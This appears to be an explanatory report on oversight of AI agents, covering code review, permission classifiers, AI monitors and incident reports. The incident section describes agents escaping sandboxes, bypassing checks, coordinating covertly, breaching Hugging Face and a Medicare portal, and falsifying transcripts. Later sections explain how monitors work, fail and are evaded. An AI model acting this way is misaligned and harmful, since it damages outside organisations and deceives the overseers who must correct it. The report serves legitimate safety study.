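These percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session, because most sessions were never flagged. They also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automated ones, and 63 of each kind contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions and flagged 1,000 manual and 2,625 automated sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two kinds were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

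People also chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake does serious damage. But automated sessions may run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm, so the classifier could be better than the comparison suggests.

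The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer. It is better evidence that manual approval sometimes fails outside experiments, because agents caused serious harm that users hadn't requested in sessions where people were supposed to be approving the agents' actions.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before they had agents. A developer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read, discuss and approve before anyone merges them into the main version. The software records each step, so researchers can study how review changes as AI writes more of the code.

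*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

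The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to review. The amount of reading per reviewer grew even more, because the median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
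| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person reviewed it with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. Among pull requests that a person did review, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of how much detailed review they could do. The missing comments don't prove that they stopped reading, since a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

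The company's reviewers did more review in total but still fell behind. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment was about 1.7 times as high as before. The share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

The delays followed the same pattern. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 114 hours from start to finish at the worst point in 2025 and at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company kept up by sending less of its code through this kind of review. This moved it partway towards the arrangement Monperrus recommends, in which agents review routine changes.

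#### Whether flat reverts mean that quality held

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a merged change found to be a mistake, fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written work, but they opened more pull requests for new features too, and the difference between the two increases was negligible.

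He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, since somebody would probably have noticed if the code had been much worse. The result may also mean that silent approvals had never caught many faults, so the company lost little by having fewer of them, or that the AI reviewers caught the faults instead.

But a revert happens only after someone finds a fault and decides to undo the change. As fewer people read the code, fewer can find faults in it. AI also makes fixes quicker to write, so a developer may repair a bad change that she would once have reverted. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold by the study's estimate, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

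Some faults also take a long time to cause trouble. Code that is hard to understand, for example, may become a problem only when someone has to change it. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of this code had been in use for less than six months when the data ended. A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence about obvious, urgent faults but weak evidence about slow or hidden ones.

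#### The opposite trend in public code

One company's experience may not be typical, especially as this one encouraged AI use and did not limit spending. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a different trend in public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the usual 14% for human-written ones. The people running these projects may have become more careful after seeing what agents produced.

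However, the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had asked the agent to do it. The equivalent share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such data can't show whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker. It makes sense to count her when asking only whether any person checked the agent, but she may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task because she wrote the instruction.

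### Half a million lines in 11 days

In July 2026, a port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days under one engineer. The engineer would have had to read 34 lines a minute, day and night, to read all of it in that time. At an assumed careful reading speed of 500 lines an hour, it would have taken about 27 forty-hour weeks.

Tests and automated checks took the place of reading the code. They are especially useful for a port, which rewrites an existing program without meaning to change what it does, because the original program already defines the correct behaviour. Each of the original's tests supplies an input and the expected result, so developers can run the same tests on the new version. When one fails, the agent can correct its code and try again without waiting for a person. A compiler, which turns source code into something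 a computer can run, also rejects certain kinds of mistake before any test begins.

The engineer then has to review the list of failures and the tests, which takes far less time than reading every line of code. This works only if the agent hasn't weakened the tests to make its code pass, which the engineer can check quickly by comparing them with the originals. Tests may still miss slow code, security flaws or unusual inputs that nobody thought to include.

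The port is good evidence that people can sometimes supervise long runs without reading the whole record. But it doesn't show that one engineer could supervise any half-million-line project in 11 days, because most new software comes without tests like the port's, and even good tests don't reveal side effects.

### Giving up oversight or moving it

These observations could mean that people are giving up oversight, since they bypass permission checks, let agents run longer and merge code that nobody has read. They could also mean that people are moving their attention to plans, interruptions and tests. Anthropic favours the second reading and has a commercial interest in it, because people will use an agent more if they don't have to approve every step.

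For permission prompts, the second reading is more convincing. People who stop answering them lose a check that caught few dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. That check also can't catch harm spread over several ordinary actions. If people spend the time they save questioning plans and reading results, oversight might even improve. The usage data can't confirm this, because Anthropic didn't measure what people did with that time.

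A colleague who reviews a pull request may know things that nobody has written into the tests, such as that another team depends on the old behaviour or that someone tried the same idea last year and it failed. When the share of code that people comment on falls by nearly half, some of these problems probably go unmentioned. Reverts would reveal only the ones that caused trouble soon after the merge.

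The fieldwork in the biology laboratory gives an idea of what it takes to move oversight successfully. One task was to decide from video when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when in the air. A trained AI classifier could have used more of the video's information, but the lead researcher could instead use a simple rule that counted a leg as moving when its speed was above 20. He could draw that cut-off as a line on a graph and see whether the labels matched the movement. The team also had to restrict the analysis to periods when the fly was walking, because leg movements mean something else when it is grooming.

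The researcher could check the work quickly because he knew how flies walk and could choose a method whose errors he would be able to see. Passi and Singh argue that most agents give users ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, but not enough information to know when to intervene. The laboratory was also an unusually favourable setting because the team was studying how well agents did scientific work. They ran the agents on prepared tasks and examined the records afterwards. Someone using an agent to meet a deadline has much less time to examine records, and less reason to look for a problem when the result seems right.

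## Incident reports: what went unnoticed, and for how long

Unlike usage data, incident reports start from harm that somebody has already found. Investigators can work backwards to establish when the harm began, whether anyone was reviewing the run, what made the harm visible and who noticed it first.

### An hour of trying

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

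In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better training schedule. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

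OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done little damage, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. A reviewer who saw only the result would have found a better training method and no sign of a problem.

In another run, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. An automated check blocked the first attempt, but the model then bypassed it. OpenAI concludes that each step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved, so monitoring single actions is no longer enough.

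This run supports a slightly narrower conclusion. The model wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the check. A person who read that would probably not have accepted the steps. They passed because the check examined only the actions, not the text explaining them. As with the office-supplies payments, the evidence existed but didn't reach whatever was making the decision.

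OpenAI says that limited, monitored use let it identify these problems, but it gives no dates and doesn't say who noticed them first. It paused access to the model. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so before restoring limited access, it trained the model to remember them better and added a monitor that reads whole trajectories.

### The attack on Hugging Face

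In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

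METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

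Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work, so longer runs created more opportunity for trouble as well as more for reviewers to read.

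In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They also put great effort into fooling an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but no such check existed. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting the software. They could have submitted those strings for full marks, and outcome review would have recorded a success.

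#### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as an account of signals OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Agents posted their first message on an earlier version of the board on May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using it and noticed some forbidden internet access.

On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

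The server crashed under the agents' traffic on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its evaluations on July 7. By July 8, the agents had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the board or of what the agents' communication meant.

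The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

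OpenAI found the connection while responding to a different problem. On July 19, its security tool flagged unusual activity inside its own network, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

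The same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, in which it reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since access had resumed several weeks earlier. That may have been accurate for the use it described. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning mainly in internal coding, and the ExploitGym agents were part of research work that the monitoring mostly didn't cover.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

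Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for the message board's location. Excluding duplicates, they had about 1,300 transcripts, as well as a copy of the board.

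Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. If each contained only one million, with no repeated text, it would be about 750,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, one transcript would take 50 hours to read, and all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or over 30 years of full-time work. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read three or four transcripts. Spending ten seconds on each of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would have taken 175 hours.

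The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. The investigators tried to spot-check the analysis, but single passages were hard to interpret out of context, and the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges that, in practice, the team had to rely heavily on the agents' judgement.

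The analysis agents sometimes showed poor judgement. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators took some time to notice such errors. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The agent analysing it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

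GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. They think a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but say nobody could have done the work unaided in the time available.

By August 2026, human reviewers could no longer carry out an investigation of this size unaided. The investigators also had an easier task than someone watching the agents in July, because they knew an attack had happened and roughly where to look.

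#### A record the agents had altered

Trajectory review depends on an accurate record. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that an agent had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that returned a word it couldn't have produced. But the AI classifiers used to search for falsified entries missed some, and more careful forgeries would have been harder to find.

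OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log. Even so, a company that relies on trajectory review would need to know which of its records an agent can change.

The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. Early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many of them were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation is probably the better one, because it draws on the agents' reasoning at the time and fits the fact that they already had the hidden strings. However,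 it depends on passages that AI agents selected.

#### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder reports that METR has argued for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months.

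METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover the company's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's admission that staff let a run continue on June 27 is easy to believe, because the company had little to gain from inventing it. Its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack deserves more caution, because OpenAI designed that monitoring after learning what had happened.

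### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. It visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent got past the restrictions. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian government described the impact as relatively minor.

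The Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost eight weeks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on August 11 while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. OpenAI had begun that review because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in November, dates the discovery to August 12 and reports that officials saw the email on September 11.

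The 84 days between the breach and the email therefore include 54 in which OpenAI didn't know about the breach and 30 in which it knew but hadn't told the government. Better review could have shortened only the first period. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the 30-day delay at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

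The government's own systems had not detected the agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports from the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

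In July 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations dated back to April, roughly three months before the disclosure.

### How long each problem went unnoticed

The dates for the first three events in this table come from OpenAI's technical report. The count for the Medicare portal ends on August 11 and would be a day longer based on the tabled documents.

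| Event | Began | OpenAI found it | Delay | What made it visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' first message board | May 12 | About May 26 | About 14 days | A team saw an agent using it |
| Takeover of the package server | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days | The server crashed |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | An alert about other activity, then matching credentials |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days | A review of past runs |

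Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems within about two days, a week before OpenAI did. A victim with good security can notice an intrusion without knowing about the run that caused it. The Medicare portal had no such protection, and nobody knew about the breach until someone reviewed the agents' records.

These delays are probably shorter than usual, because the table can't include a breach from June that nobody has found yet. Disruptive incidents are also more likely to be discovered than quiet ones. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. Information Age reports that 50 petabytes of data are under AI-assisted review and that OpenAI has informed over 100 organisations. Some of those notices may concern trivial contact with a website, but the number suggests the publicly known cases are a small part of the total.

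Incident reports also can't show how risky an ordinary run is, because nobody has published a count of comparable runs in which nothing happened. The ExploitGym agents were not typical of everyday use because they had unusually large budgets, weakened safeguards and, often, impossible tasks. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it gives customers, and found that the tendency to compromise other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

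### Whether more reading would have helped

Some of the harm began with faulty tests. The speedrun model had two conflicting instructions about where to publish, ExploitGym included tasks that agents couldn't complete, and Anthropic misconfigured its evaluations. Better preparation could have prevented some of this harm without any review of the runs. But developers won't find every mistake in advance, especially when they run thousands of tests, so they still need a way to notice when an agent responds badly to a faulty test.

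Apparently nobody was reviewing most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, or the one that entered the Medicare portal, while they ran. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how well people catch faults when they do review a run.

A sample might have been enough to discover the message board. Suppose that OpenAI launched 40,000 agents, so that the 1,200 on the board made up 3% of them. The chance that a random sample of 100 runs includes at least one of the 1,200 is

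1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

or 95%. At 50 hours each, reading the sample in full would take 5,000 hours, and the attack began less than three days after the agents set up the new board. A keyword search would have been much faster, as it was when OpenAI selected transcripts for METR, but only for someone who already knew what to search for.

By June 27, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders had identified the message board and the route to other systems, but the run continued. More reading time or a better summary might not have changed the decision to let it continue, because the staff already had the main facts and judged them harmless enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

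## Tests of AI-assisted review

METR's investigators had AI agents read the transcripts after the attack. Developers also use AI systems to review runs in progress, when actions can still be stopped. These systems differ in how much of a run they read, and the published tests vary considerably in quality.

### Ruling on one action at a time

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one part of the disk and run local commands. For anything else, such as fetching a web page, it has to ask the user. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests. The second agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives Codex a reason, and more than half the time Codex then finds an acceptable way to carry on. After repeated refusals, the software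 stops the run.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 20 seconds per request, approving all 720 manually would have taken the user four hours, compared with one minute for the three that reached the user under auto-review. The real saving is probably smaller, because many users already switch approval prompts off or approve commands they haven't understood.

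Dangerous actions are too rare in real use to measure how many Auto-review catches, so the team also tested it on synthetic ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. In another test it caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but a run counted as caught if Auto-review refused any action in it, even one that came after the damage.

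To measure false alarms, the team used real requests that users had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This rate measures agreement with users. Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job with different information. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without it. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions so far, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again, this time writing out its reasoning.

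| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both decisions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second decision removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

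Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a run would reach 20 mistaken refusals after about 5,000 actions, so a very long run would need a person even if the agent did nothing wrong.

The classifier has some of the memory that a single permission prompt lacks, so it could add up the office-supplies payments. But it doesn't see the results of actions, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it was trying to cancel or made the name up. Nothing would have led this classifier, Auto-review or a person answering permission prompts to check whether the shop's backup was on again.

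### Following the whole run

The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model reads the trajectory as it grows, so it can connect steps that look harmless separately. If it finds signs that the model is circumventing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the run while the agent is stopped and decides whether it may continue.

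To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the remaining misses "were all judged to be low-severity". In the post, OpenAI gives no catch rate and doesn't say who judged the severity, though it was presumably its own staff.

The examples leave some room for disagreement. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model connected to several of its user's other machines and tried to connect to other employees' machines, without a good reason. A judge who rated what the model attempted might have been stricter than one who rated the damage.

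Rerunning old failures is a sensible first test, because a monitor that misses them is inadequate, but it provides weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in the rerun. The post gives no false alarm rate, although OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

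### Pointing a person to the decisions that matter

Agents make many decisions that are neither dangerous nor forbidden but that the user would still want to know about. For example, if an agent analysing a survey drops every incomplete record, it changes which people the results describe. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI monitors can find such decisions and the evidence for them.

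The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples. In one, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to identify the behaviour that the documentation no longer mentioned. In another, they seeded five faults in each program by changing its behaviour. For example, one program that should score only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The programs still passed all their existing tests, but for each change the researchers wrote a new test that failed only when that change was present.

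The remaining set is closest to trajectory review. It uses real coding-agent sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to find the decision the user was about to object to.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, that organises the record before the monitor reads it. A program that uses no AI model puts each request together with the actions that followed and the agent's response, then groups these by task and links related tasks. Every item keeps a reference to its place in the original record, so a person can look it up.

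On the real sessions, the two best of eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55 of 100 when they read the raw record and in 61 with the graph. The task was easier than real monitoring because the monitors were told that every session contained such a decision.

Averaged over three models, the success rate with the raw record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the rate for the longest third to 53%. The median session in that third had about 86,000 tokens, far fewer than the millions in many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Longer sessions may also have been harder for reasons other than their length, so extending this trend to much longer runs would be guesswork.

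Sun and colleagues also tested three models on 50 sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without one.

| Monitor | Reported when it should, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Reported when it should, graph | False alarms, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna caught nearly everything because it raised an alarm in nearly every session. GLM-5.3 with the graph missed almost half the important decisions but was better at telling the two kinds of session apart, with a *d′* of about 1.1 compared with 0.6 for Luna.

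Important decisions are probably rarer in practice than in this test. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions contained one, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 27 of them but also 152 of the other 950, so only 15% of its alerts would be right. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and might do better with more reasoning.

These scores measure how well AI monitors find decisions, not how much time the monitors save a person or whether they help her judge the work better. The monitors may not improve her judgment, since Microsoft's new interface made its users more confident but hardly more accurate.

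The researchers also connected the graph to Codex and ran five tasks, each once with the graph and once without. In one task, Codex compared ways of training a classifier. One version got 90 of 120 validation examples right, and the baseline got 86. Without the graph, Codex reported the better score and recommended that version. With the graph, Codex traced the extra training data and found that 8 of the 80 added examples were altered copies of validation records, so it reported the problem and kept the baseline. The five tasks came from publicly documented problems of this kind, so they show how the graph can help but not how often it would.

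### Whether agents should review agents

Monperrus argues that agents should take over most code review completely, partly because human review achieves so little. He cites research at Microsoft which found that code reviews don't catch deep logic errors, and another study in which most comments were about style, small improvements or the purpose of a change. Agents can do this work faster and also run the tests.

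He argues that human review is even weaker when an agent wrote the code. The code usually looks plausible and its logic takes too much effort to trace, so the reviewer approves it because the tests pass. He proposes having an independent agent review the code. People would see only the changes that this agent is unsure about or that are high-risk, such as a new architecture or code that someone has to be legally accountable for.

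The rise in silent approvals at the company that doubled its output fits his account of human review. His evidence that agents can replace human reviewers is weaker. He relies partly on agents' success on SWE-bench, a test in which they fix reported problems in real software, but fixing a known problem is different from noticing an unreported one. His argument also covers only code changes, and the shop's paused backup would not have appeared in any code change.

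#### Shared blind spots

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. He suggests using several reviewers, possibly built on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change goes through. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss only about 3%, but if they always miss the same actions, the second reviewer catches nothing more. Monperrus does not measure which case is closer to the truth.

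Giving reviewers different information may help more than giving them different models. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. But OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was bypassing a check, and a reviewer that never reads explanations would miss that. A company could use one reviewer that reads only actions and another that reads the reasoning, since the two are less likely to fail together.

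#### Cases that nobody flags

In OpenAI's example, the user had to consider three of 10,000 actions. If Auto-review had wrongly approved one of the others, nothing would have alerted her. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for experts, and that approving output without understanding it is meaningless. Monperrus would agree that such approvals are worth little, but he concludes that people should stop giving them.

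It is better to have people check a random sample of the actions the AI reviewer approved. If one approved action in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 20 seconds each, checking the sample takes about 17 hours, however many actions the agents perform. An auditor who recognises only half of the dangerous actions needs a sample of 6,000 for the same chance of catching one. Auditors also have to read some whole runs to find harm that depends on several actions.

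#### Errors that a summary hides

A person who receives a flagged case usually also gets the reviewer's summary of it, which may be wrong. One of METR's analysis agents described a deceptive code change without making clear that it was deceptive. Links to the original record, like those in the behaviour graph, let a person check the summary. They work best for errors in what the summary includes, because an important fact that it leaves out has no link to follow.

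Even when a monitor finds the right evidence, it may explain it poorly. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra cited correct evidence in 58 of the real sessions instead of 54, but it described the decisions no better. A person who checks only that the cited passage exists could accept a poor explanation of it.

#### Checking the reviewer

A company can test its AI reviewer by planting faults in some runs and counting how many the reviewer catches, and can count false alarms on clean runs. Whoever planted the faults already knows the right answer, so the company doesn't need another AI system to check the reviewer. If it used one, someone would have to check that system too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* applies a similar principle. On coding tasks where researchers can reliably measure whether a model is cheating to get a better score, they test whether a monitor can detect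 the cheating from the model's reasoning or actions.

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of faults, a company would have to plant about 300 and see the reviewer catch every one. The planted faults also have to resemble those that agents really produce. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks of data but 17% of the real overreaching actions. These were different kinds of action, so the comparison isn't exact, but a company that tested only the synthetic leaks would have been too optimistic about the classifier.

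Developers also report that monitors can be evaded under adversarial conditions, so a monitor that scores well on ordinary faults may still fail there. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as better at avoiding monitoring, so a company would need to repeat its tests when it adopts a new model.

### How long current methods will keep working

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, based on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, as well as published research and the team's own analysis.

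According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the report, current oversight methods largely work well on current systems but depend on features that future systems may not have. Models currently do much of their reasoning in text that people and monitors can read, and they have only a limited ability to recognise a test and behave differently in it, though that ability is already growing. Developers don't routinely measure many of these features, so they could lose some oversight without noticing.

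The report came out before the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack doesn't clearly contradict it, because OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning mostly didn't cover the agents involved. In a longer summary, the report's lead author, Taylor, says developers could probably have prevented some past failures by using methods that already existed.

Several of these possible changes would matter especially in long runs. An agent that works for days has to store what it has learned, which today's systems do in text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories in a form that people can't read, or keep changing the model itself between sessions. A reviewer could then have a complete list of the agent's actions and still not know what it remembered when it chose them.

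The experts disagreed about whether monitoring agents' actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones will be enough. If it is, losing the ability to read agents' reasoning would matter much less. Taylor and colleagues consider monitoring actions a useful minimum for tasks where harmful actions are easy to recognise, but insufficient by itself. The cases in which harm was spread over many ordinary actions support their view. The experts also disagreed about whether new designs that reason without text will replace today's models, and whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal much about its behaviour in real use. Some doubted that a model trained to be honest about its reasoning would stay honest outside training.

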